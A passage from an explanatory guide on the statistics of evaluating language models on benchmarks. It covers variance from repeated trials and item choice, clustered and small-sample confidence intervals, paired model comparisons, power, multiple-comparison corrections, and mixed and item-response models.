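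The best number of trials per item also depends on cost. If generating answers were the only expense, an evaluator interested in the population would always do best to run more items once each, but good items are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues show that when a new item costs c times as much as one answer, the best number of trials is √(cW/B). If a new chemistry question cost as much as 100 answers, the developer should run each question about nine times. The exact number is not critical, since precision changes slowly around the best value.

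Another reason to run at least two trials is that one trial cannot separate B from W. A model that always gives the same answers could score 140 out of 200, and so could one with a 70% chance of answering each item correctly. The margin for the fixed test is zero for the first model and 6.4 points for the second. With a single run, an evaluator can report 6.4 points as a safe upper limit on the margin but cannot give a more exact figure.

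With several trials per item, each item's contribution to W is the share of trials that succeeded times the share that failed, multiplied by K/(K − 1). An item that the model solved twice in five attempts gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.30. The average over all items estimates W. The estimate of B is the variance of the items' success shares minus W/K, because the shares would vary a little by chance even if every item were equally hard.

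Some evaluators instead run the whole test five times and measure the spread of the five overall scores. This estimates the same within-item noise but wastes most of the data. In a simulation by Wang with 100 items and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of the item-by-item estimate. The evaluator needs no split for the population margin and can average each item's trials and treat the 200 averages as the data.

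A worse shortcut is to treat all 1,000 answers as independent. That gives the chemistry test a margin of 2.8 points, which is too wide for the fixed test (1.9) and too narrow for the population (5.1). On the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues found that this pooled interval was typically about twice the correct width for the fixed set and half the correct width for new problems. When they used intervals suited to new problems, they could not separate the models in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking, including both pairs within the top three.

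### Why lowering the temperature changes the target

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give the same answer nearly every time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance.

At the lower temperature, each of the 72 uncertain items on the chemistry test would come out the same way every time. Suppose the model always gets 36 of them right. The score is still 70% and W falls to zero, but B rises from 0.12 to 0.21 because every item is now a certain success or a certain failure. More trials can't reduce B, so the company's margin is 6.4 points however many the developer runs. Five trials at the ordinary temperature would have given a margin of 5.1 points, because repetition reduces the variation measured by W.

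Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score. The chemistry model picks the right option half the time on each of those 72 items. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three other options, the right option is always its most likely answer. A model that chooses a letter without reasoning first would then get all 72 right at temperature zero, raising its score to 88%. That score accurately measures the model at temperature zero, but it is a poor guide to how often users at the ordinary temperature will get a correct answer.

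Zhang and colleagues compared sampling with always taking the likeliest next word on four open models, using 50 samples per item at a temperature of 0.7. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0% with sampling and 24.8% without it. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the same model scored 71.1% with sampling and 74.5% without it. Ministral 8B scored 3.4 points higher without sampling on MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 items, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Many of the other differences were under two points, but an evaluator can't assume that the shift will be small or know its direction beforehand.

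Wang's results on the coding benchmark CRUXEval also show the variance shifting between components. In comparisons between models, within-item noise was larger than between-item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

The temperature is part of the system under test, so it belongs in the definition of the estimand. If a product will run at temperature zero, the evaluator should test it at zero. Some developers don't let users set the temperature, as with OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models in the LeetCode study.

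Evaluators can remove within-item noise from some tests without changing the target. When a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, an evaluator with access to its probabilities can use the probability of the correct letter as the item's score. This removes W and leaves B unchanged. Miller recommends this method where it is possible, but it does not work for models that reason before they answer.

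### NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, NIST's announcement compares several ways of computing a 95% interval. The most familiar, which NIST calls the simple average, divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of items.

This simple interval is valid for generalized accuracy. Running more trials per item and using them properly makes it narrower, and a statistical model with additional assumptions narrows it further. The simple interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty about the choice of items, even though the items are fixed. The estimated scores hardly differ between the methods.

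An interval can be much too wide in this way. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the items and never solves the rest. It scores exactly 50% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling noise. With 200 items, the simple method would still give a margin of 6.9 points. Ye also examined real data with many runs per item, computing statistics such as the share of items a model solved in at least 64 of 128 runs. The variance of such a share on the fixed items was typically about 6% of what it would be with newly drawn items.

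It is more serious to use an interval built for the fixed test to describe the population, because the interval will be too narrow and may suggest a difference between models where the evidence is weak. An interval built for the population is only wider than necessary when applied to the fixed test.

NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose a rival to the chemistry model scores 74%, which is 4 points higher, also with five trials per item and about the same variances. For these 200 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so the rival is better on them. For similar items, the margin is about 7.3 points if the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, so the 4-point lead could easily be luck. Comparing the models item by item would usually narrow the second margin, though perhaps not enough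 to rule out luck.

Both conclusions can be true. The rival's lead of about eight questions may be due to which questions were chosen for this test, and another set of 200 might favor the first model. Wang gives a simpler example in which the answers have no randomness. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. B is certainly better on those questions, but on a new set of 100, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score at least two points above or below 50, since the standard deviation of its score is five points.

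### Nobody drew the questions at random

The formula for the population assumes that the benchmark's items are a random sample of that population, but they usually aren't. People write questions, collect them from exams, and throw out the ones that seem too easy. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmark articles, found that only 17.1% used random sampling at all, and 7.0% used it exclusively. In 12.3%, the items came entirely from data that was easy to get.

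In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) describe this problem in criminology. Their example is a researcher who surveys the women living in one shelter for victims of domestic violence. The researcher might call them a random sample of all the women whom the same social forces could have brought to a shelter, but no such population exists and nobody drew a sample from it. The definition is also circular, because the population is whatever the data would be a random sample of. Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

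Economists have raised a related complaint in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017). A researcher with data on all 50 American states can compare the average outcomes of two groups of states with no sampling error, so the standard error should be zero. Many researchers report a positive one anyway, thereby treating the states as a sample from an imaginary population. Abadie and colleagues would prefer that researchers decide what they want to know before choosing the statistics.

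The objection is correct about how people build benchmarks, and this can matter in practice. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers, and a standard error computed from the AIME results would not show this.

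Evaluators still have reason to account for the choice of items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* deals with the same dispute in brain imaging, where researchers show volunteers a set of pictures or words and draw conclusions about pictures or words in general. The paper observes that most researchers would distrust a study with five people in each condition, yet many accept equally small sets of stimuli. Leaving out the variation between items amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is less believable than assuming random sampling when the claim is about chemistry questions in general.

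One reply is therefore to keep the superpopulation but call it an assumption. Miller introduces it with the word "suppose", and NIST wants evaluators to adopt a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. The 5.1-point margin then describes how far the score would typically move if the same people wrote another 200 questions in the same way. It leaves out any bias in how they choose questions, so readers should treat it as a minimum.

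An evaluator can partly test this assumption by commissioning a second batch of questions, the kind of real replication Berk and Freedman recommend. If the assumption holds, the model's scores on two batches of 200 should differ by more than about 7 points only one time in twenty. A larger gap would suggest that the batches came from different populations. Splitting the original 200 questions in half is cheaper but much less informative, because both halves share the same slant.

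Another reply is to report accuracy on the fixed test and claim nothing broader. Berk and Freedman accept similar reasoning for a researcher planning services for the women now in the shelter, who can treat them as the whole population and needs no sampling theory. This is honest, but readers will generalize from the score anyway, without an interval to show how uncertain that generalization is.

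Zhou and colleagues combine the two replies. They took the most recent LeetCode problems instead of sampling from a defined population, so they call the superpopulation reading an "idealisation" and report the fixed-benchmark reading alongside it.

The best reply, when it is possible, is to draw the items at random from a real pool. The software company in the earlier example did this when it took 200 bugs from a list of the 3,000 that its staff had fixed. Statisticians correct for the size of the pool, N, by multiplying the B/n term by 1 − n/N. With the variances of the chemistry test and five trials per item, the margin would be 5.0 points for a pool of 3,000 and 3.9 for a pool of 400. For a pool of 200, the test includes every item, so the margin is 1.9 points, the same as for a fixed test.

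Records of real use can serve as a pool. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often models misbehave. It lists its exclusions, including business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and says its estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Although the study concerns behavior, a capability test could define its population in the same way.

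Random sampling may produce too few of the cases that matter most. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, drew a proportional sample from a list of every message users sent, but only 40 of the sampled messages required the model to remember something from earlier. The researchers added 364 more such messages to make comparisons more precise. They calculate rates for overall traffic only from the proportional sample, because a rate from the combined messages would not represent either group.

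Even with a defined pool, some assumptions remain. The 3,000 bugs are in the past, and the company wants to know about next year's, so it still has to judge whether the new bugs will be similar. It can base that judgment on the old bugs and what has changed since, whereas with an undefined superpopulation it would have nothing to compare.

### Which target suits which decision

The engineer should use benchmark accuracy. If last week's update lowered the score from 70% to 67%, the engineer wants to know whether the model got worse on these items, so the variance between items is irrelevant. With one trial per item before and after the update, the margin of error on the change is about 5.9 points, too wide to tell whether the 3-point drop is real. With five trials per item, the margin is about 2.6 points, so the drop is probably real.

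Benchmark accuracy is also a suitable measure when the test contains every question of interest. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with a published list of questions and a set of important open problems. A proof of a famous conjecture matters even though it is a sample of one. Ye adds audits of a fixed collection, such as a company checking a model on every document in its archive.

A safety team may want to know what share of a fixed set of items a model could ever solve, given enough attempts. More trials do not fully settle this. Ye shows that the data can provide a useful lower limit on that share but hardly any upper limit. If a model fails an item five times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 45%, since a model with that chance would fail all five attempts 5% of the time. After 128 failures, the chance could still be about 2%, which may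 matter to someone who can make thousands of attempts.

A buyer choosing a model for new work and a researcher claiming that a training method improves reasoning both need an estimate of generalized accuracy. The buyer also has reason to ask whether the benchmark represents the right population of questions. A company with a few hundred of its own past chemistry questions would probably learn more from testing models on a random sample of those than from a larger public test.

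Leaderboards are harder to classify. Ye counts a comparison of two models on the same published problems as a fixed-benchmark question. Wang thinks people usually care about the underlying ability, and calls the intervals published for Terminal-Bench incorrect because they reflect only the variation between runs. Such intervals suit a claim about which model did best on Terminal-Bench's own tasks. But most people who consult a leaderboard are choosing a model for other tasks, so underlying ability seems the better default target.

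An evaluator who doesn't know what readers will do with a score can report both margins. For the chemistry test, with five trials per item, the entry could read, "Accuracy on these 200 questions is 70% ± 1.9 points. Estimated accuracy on similar questions is 70% ± 5.1 points, if these 200 are treated as a random sample of them." Publishing the result of every trial on every item would let readers check both figures and calculate others.

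## What a standard error assumes

The margin for similar questions in that entry comes from a formula that is correct only under certain conditions. The standard error of a score is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n item scores. If each item is scored as right or wrong, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items the model got right. For 140 right out of 200, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points.

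The standard error formula assumes that each item is an independent random draw. Using it to build a confidence interval also assumes that there are many items. People who use it to compare models often assume as well that the models' results are unrelated and that nobody made any other comparisons. Each of these assumptions often fails, sometimes by enough to change the conclusion.

The right-or-wrong version also assumes that no answer gets partial credit. If a model scores 0.5 on half of the 200 items and 0.9 on the other half, its mean is again 70%, but the item scores vary much less. The correct standard error is then 1.4 points, not the 3.2 that the right-or-wrong version gives. Miller considered some of the Llama 3 intervals too wide because Meta's report used the right-or-wrong version for every test, even those with partial credit.

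### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 200 chemistry questions are about 40 lab reports, with five questions on each. A model that misreads a report will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so five questions about one report give the evaluator less information than five questions about different reports. The usual formula doesn't account for this and gives a standard error that is too small.

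A clustered standard error corrects for correlation between questions on the same report. For each report, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each of the five scores, adds up the differences, and squares the total. The evaluator then adds these squares over all 40 reports, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of questions. If questions on the same report are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the usual standard error. If the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the result is the standard error of a 40-question test.

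Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

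Squaring the ratio gives the factor by which grouping reduces the effective sample size. MGSM's 2,500 items provide as much information as about 700 independent ones, and DROP's 9,622 provide as much as about 1,000.

The loss depends on the size of the groups and on how similar the items within each group are. Survey statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. With five questions per report and a ρ of 0.3, the chemistry test's variance would be 2.2 times as large, and its margin would grow from 6.4 points to 9.4.

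Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates, using GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. A small model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

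Tasks from the same code repository are much less alike. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found a ρ of about 0.03. But even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories, so the formula gives a standard error at least 1.5 times the usual one for claims about new repositories.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. The evaluator uses the groups in the test to estimate how much groups differ, and two or three provide little information about that. When Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole groups, its 95% intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that formula-based intervals for grouped texts need two corrections to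 be accurate. One accounts for the smaller effective sample, and the other replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one when there are few groups.

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widening the usual interval accordingly. On the mathematics problems, this raised coverage to at least 93% for single attempts, but coverage for pass@16 was still only 76% with ten templates. For planning a SWE-bench test, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

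An evaluator can find the groups by checking how the questions were produced, for example whether they share a passage, template or repository, or are translations of the same problem. The right grouping also depends on the estimand. For the MGSM figure, Miller treats the 250 problems as the random sample, which suits a claim about new problems in the same ten languages. To support a claim about languages in general, an evaluator would have to treat the languages as the sample.

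That can make a large difference. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) ran four models on a question-answering benchmark in several languages. Repeating the test within one language would typically change a model's score by about one point, but its scores in different languages had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. With a standard deviation of 12 points, a test in nine languages would estimate the model's average score across languages in general with a standard error of 4 points, however many questions there were in each language. The engineer from the earlier example, who cares only about the items in the test, can ignore this.

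### Small tests and near-perfect scores

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. That multiplier comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators should not rely on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

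If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20), which is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, since a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 20 right more than a third of the time. The formula fails here because it estimates the variance from the score itself, and that estimate is zero when the score is perfect.

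An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, does not assume a bell curve. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a result at least this good would happen 2.5% of the time. For 20 correct answers out of 20, solving p²⁰ = 0.025 gives a lower end of 83%, so the interval is 83% to 100%.

The Wilson interval still assumes a bell curve, but it improves on the usual formula by calculating the standard error separately for each possible true accuracy. It includes every accuracy for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of that accuracy. The result is close to what the usual formula would give after adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the data.

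A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each accuracy was before the test. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The evaluator updates the prior with the test results and reports the middle 95% of the new distribution as the interval. The table compares the methods on three results.

| Method | 20 right out of 20 | 198 right out of 200 | 140 right out of 200 |
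|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% | 97.6% to 100.4% | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| Exact | 83.2% to 100% | 96.4% to 99.9% | 63.1% to 76.3% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 96.4% to 99.7% | 63.3% to 75.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 96.5% to 99.7% | 63.3% to 75.9% |

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when a model gets only a few items wrong or only a few right, so the number of items isn't the only thing to check. If a model answers 140 of 200 items correctly, the choice of formula hardly matters. If it answers 198 correctly, the usual interval includes scores above 100%.

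Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals on real data, including a test by the company LangChain in which agents spell out 20 strings using a separate tool for each letter. They also drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

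Bootstrapping can also fail on small tests. A bootstrap draws new samples from the test's own items, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. If the model got all 20 items right, every new sample also scores 100%, so the estimated error is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found common bootstrap intervals unreliable on small tests, as did Anglin. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against them below 100 items, and the software described there reports no statistics below 15.

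### Simple, exact or Bayesian methods

Miller recommends the usual formula, considers bootstrapping unnecessary for most tests, and argues that the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept this for benchmarks with thousands of items. They object that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough for a particular test, and that the alternatives are about as easy to compute and no worse on large tests.

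For a single right-or-wrong score on independent items, their argument seems stronger. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and needs no prior. The exact interval suits someone who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

The case for Bayesian methods in particular is less clear. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. A 95% Bayesian interval must then contain the truth 95% of the time on average, so the good result was guaranteed. The results were more modest when the prior did not match, but Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual formula's.

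In their simulation of grouped questions, only the Bayesian method reached the right coverage at every test size, and clustered standard errors fell short on small tests. The same caution applies, because the Bayesian method again assumed the model that had generated the data, and Qiu's results show that a non-Bayesian correction can also work if it uses information from earlier tests.

Bayesian methods have two practical advantages. They can directly estimate quantities such as the probability that model A is better than model B, though the estimate depends on the prior. They also extend easily to measures that aren't simple averages, such as the F-score. The usual formula does not apply to these measures, and ordinary bootstrap intervals for them were too narrow in the simulations. Anglin's non-Bayesian alternative adds a few imaginary right and wrong classifications to the data before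 bootstrapping.

Miller's formulas remain useful because they cover grouped questions, comparisons and planning with the same few quantities. None of the methods corrects for a biased selection of items, and on a test with hundreds of items that bias is probably larger than any difference between the intervals they produce.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose a second model gets 150 of the 200 chemistry questions right, or 75%, with one attempt at each. The standard error of its score is 3.1 points. If the two models' scores were unrelated, the variance of the gap between them would be the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the gap would be √(3.24² + 3.06²), or 4.5 points. The margin on the 5-point gap would be 8.7 points.

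But both models answered the same questions, and most questions that are hard for one are hard for the other. If the test happens to include too many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap changes less. To take account of this, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and applies the usual formula to the 200 differences. The variance of a difference is the two variances added together minus twice their covariance, which gives

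SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the models' item scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points and the margin is 6.2. The extra precision is free, but the gap is still smaller than the margin.

These results would produce that correlation:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 125 | 15 |
| First model wrong | 25 | 35 |

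*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that only the items on which the models disagree bear on whether their accuracies are equal. The models disagree on 40 items here, and the rival won 25 of them. McNemar's test calculates how often a fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven. The version Arawjo recommends gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the rival's lead could easily be luck.

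On small tests, the choice of interval matters here too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and ran much faster. This method adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement and applies a formula close to the usual one. For the chemistry models, it gives a range from 1.3 points in the first model's favor to 11.2 points in the rival's.

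Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor substitute for any of these tests. The separate 95% intervals for the two chemistry models would stop overlapping only if the models' scores differed by about 12 points, twice the difference needed for significance in the paired test.

Wang measured the noise in paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar ability is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The formula above gives this result when the correlation is 0.5. A reader can use this rule to estimate the standard error of a gap when a developer publishes only total scores. For two agents that solve about 79% of 500 tasks, the rule gives a margin of roughly 3.6 points. It is less reliable on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing, and Wang did not correct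 for grouped questions.

Repeated trials can narrow the margin further, since varying answers to the same question usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions in Wang's comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers.

On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated and uses one answer per problem. Either pairing the scores by problem or averaging over many answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. When Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 when averaged over five successive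 versions of each model.

With enough trials, though, even a trivial gap can become statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other with a 61% chance. Many repetitions would show that the second is better, yet both would score 100% if each took a majority vote over its repeated answers. An evaluator still has to decide how large a gap matters.

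### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a test will find a significant gap when there is one. If the rival's true lead is 5 points, the 200-item test has a power of only about 35%. An observed gap must exceed 6.2 points to be significant, so any significant result in the rival's favor would overstate that 5-point lead.

To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth finding, δ, and calculates

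n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For the chemistry models V is about 0.20, so finding a 5-point gap takes about 625 items. With about 306 items the margin would be exactly 5 points, but the power would be only 50%, because half of all tests would show a gap below the true one.

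Miller gives the example of a test with partial credit and a V of 1/9. Detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many have fewer, particularly when items are expensive to write. Running repeated trials of each item can make up part of the shortfall. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 items, the same number as GPQA-Diamond. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points with one trial per item and 7.5 points with ten.

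The evaluator has to guess V before the test, usually from earlier models' results. If the questions come in groups, adding more to each group may barely improve precision. With 20 of Qiu's mathematics templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation of a model's score by only about 2%. Qiu also compared four ways of dividing 100 problems among templates, with a target standard deviation of 4 points or less. Of the designs that met the target, the one with the fewest templates used 50, with two problems each.

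### Many comparisons at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison. An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. A leaderboard of nine models has 36 pairs to compare, and a study of eight models with five prompts each has 780 pairs of model-prompt combinations.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of 36 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0014. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

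*evalci* applied Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B were 1.0 apart, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B were 1.3 apart. Without correction, the usual formula gives these gaps p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so each would have been significant as a single comparison.

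This doesn't show that the models within each of the three pairs are equally good. Their answers to individual questions were not public, so the analysis had to treat their scores as unrelated. The paper notes that a paired test could reduce the number of ties but not increase it. If the correlations are near the 0.5 that Wang's rule implies, the standard errors would be about 30% smaller and all three gaps would be significant even after correction. The published table also doesn't show whether all nine scores came from the same test set-up, and a difference in set-up could easily change a score by a point.

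Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary when comparisons share the same items, because errors in those comparisons tend to occur together. Arawjo had good results with the Romano–Wolf method, which accounts for these correlations, but recommends it only for tests with at least 30 items. An evaluator screening many models who can tolerate some false positives may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits their expected share among the gaps reported as significant.

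The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. A developer who tests 20 prompts and publishes only the best result has made at least 20 comparisons. An engineer who planned a single comparison, of a model before and after an update, needs no correction.

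## Statistical models that state their assumptions

The methods above use only item scores and need no theory of why a language model gets some items right and others wrong. An evaluator can also express such a theory as a statistical model, fit it to several language models' results on the same items, and calculate accuracy from the fit. The extra assumptions can narrow the interval but, if wrong, can also shift it away from the true accuracy.

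### A simple mixed model

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression for outcomes such as right or wrong. A simple version gives each language model one number for its ability, θ, and each item one number for its difficulty, b. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b,

where the difficulties come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

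The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and taking the logarithm puts the odds on a scale with no upper or lower limit. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one point higher, and to 88% if two points higher. The regression is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed quantities and the difficulties as random draws.

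The equation is short, but it assumes a good deal.

| Assumption | In words | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | A single number sums up how good a model is at every item. | A model is strong in physics and weak in chemistry. |
| Equal discrimination | Extra ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on every item. | An item has a wrong answer key, so better models do no better on it. |
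| Independent answers | Given ability and difficulty, one answer tells us nothing about another. | Five questions are about the same lab report. |
| Bell-shaped difficulties | Most items are of middling difficulty and few are extreme. | Models find nearly every item either trivial or impossible. |
| No floor or ceiling | On a hard enough item, the chance of success falls to zero. | Guessing among four options works 25% of the time. |
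| Random items | The items are a random sample from a wider population. | The authors threw out questions that seemed easy. |

The usual standard error also needs random, independent items, but it needs none of the other assumptions.

Generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of items, does not appear in the equation. To recover it, the evaluator works out the chance of success at each difficulty and averages these chances, giving more weight to the more common difficulties:

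generalized accuracy = ∫ f(b) / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) db,

where f is the fitted bell curve. In practice, a computer can draw thousands of difficulties from the curve, calculate the chance for each, and take the mean. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of simulation to turn a GLMM's output back into probabilities.

With an ability of 2 and a σ of 3.3, the average chance of success is 70%. The between-item variance is 0.12 and the within-item variance is 0.09, both matching the chemistry model in the earlier example. An evaluator who put the mean difficulty, 0, into the equation instead of averaging would get 88%, which is the chance of success on an item of average difficulty. This is too high for the whole population because very hard items lower the average more than very easy ones can raise it.

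### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They also used simulated data. The GLMM gave the narrowest intervals in the GPQA-Diamond comparison described earlier, but NIST claims narrower intervals only for a well-specified GLMM, one whose assumptions fit how the results were produced.

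The gain may be small. If the difficulties of the 200 chemistry questions followed the bell curve above, the GLMM would narrow the margin for similar questions by only about 6%, even with unlimited trials. The model would help so little because most of the uncertainty comes from which 200 questions are in the test, and a regression does not add questions.

GLMMs also estimate each item's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers had labeled items as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level, but these labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties, whose median was near zero in all three groups. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, the labels are not a reliable basis for choosing questions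 to make the test harder for AI models.

Models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a BIG-Bench Hard task with word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", a task from the same benchmark that asks whether an argument is valid. Despite the similar averages, results on the penguin task varied less when models repeated a question, and more from one question to another, than results on the fallacies task. This may be partly because an unsure model has an even chance of guessing "valid" or "invalid" correctly on the fallacies task. For that task, repeating questions would therefore do more to narrow the interval for performance on similar questions, while adding new questions would help more on the penguin task.

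### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that educational testers use to analyze exams. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, has the same equation as the GLMM above. The two-parameter version multiplies the right-hand side by the item's discrimination, a, to give a(θ − b).

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5, and a developer improves a model's ability from 0 to 1. If the item's discrimination is 2, the chance of success rises from 27% to 73%. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chance rises only from 44% to 56%, so the item is much less useful for telling the old model from the new one. A discrimination near zero can be a sign of a faulty question.

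Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used a version with four parameters per item:

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here c is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, which is about 0.25 on a four-option question if the model guesses at random. The parameter d is the chance that a very strong model succeeds, which may be below 1 if the question is ambiguous.

Because ability and difficulty are on the same scale, an evaluator can see whether a test's difficulty suits the models taking it. The team fitted the results of 12 models on 11 benchmarks and found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0, so most of the items can hardly separate the strongest models.

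The extra parameters need a lot of data. The 11 benchmarks had 41,871 items, so the team was estimating about 167,000 item parameters from 12 models' answers to each item. An equation with the right terms can still give poor results if the evaluator cannot estimate them well. With standard fitting methods, the four-parameter version correctly predicted 71% to 72% of held-out answers, while the team's neural network, which used the same equation, predicted 80%.

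### Bayesian hierarchical models and HiBayES

AI test results often come in layers. Repeated trials belong to an item, items belong to a benchmark, and several benchmarks may cover one domain, such as coding. A hierarchical model has a term for each layer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), for example, uses terms for benchmarks, tasks, models and scaffolds.

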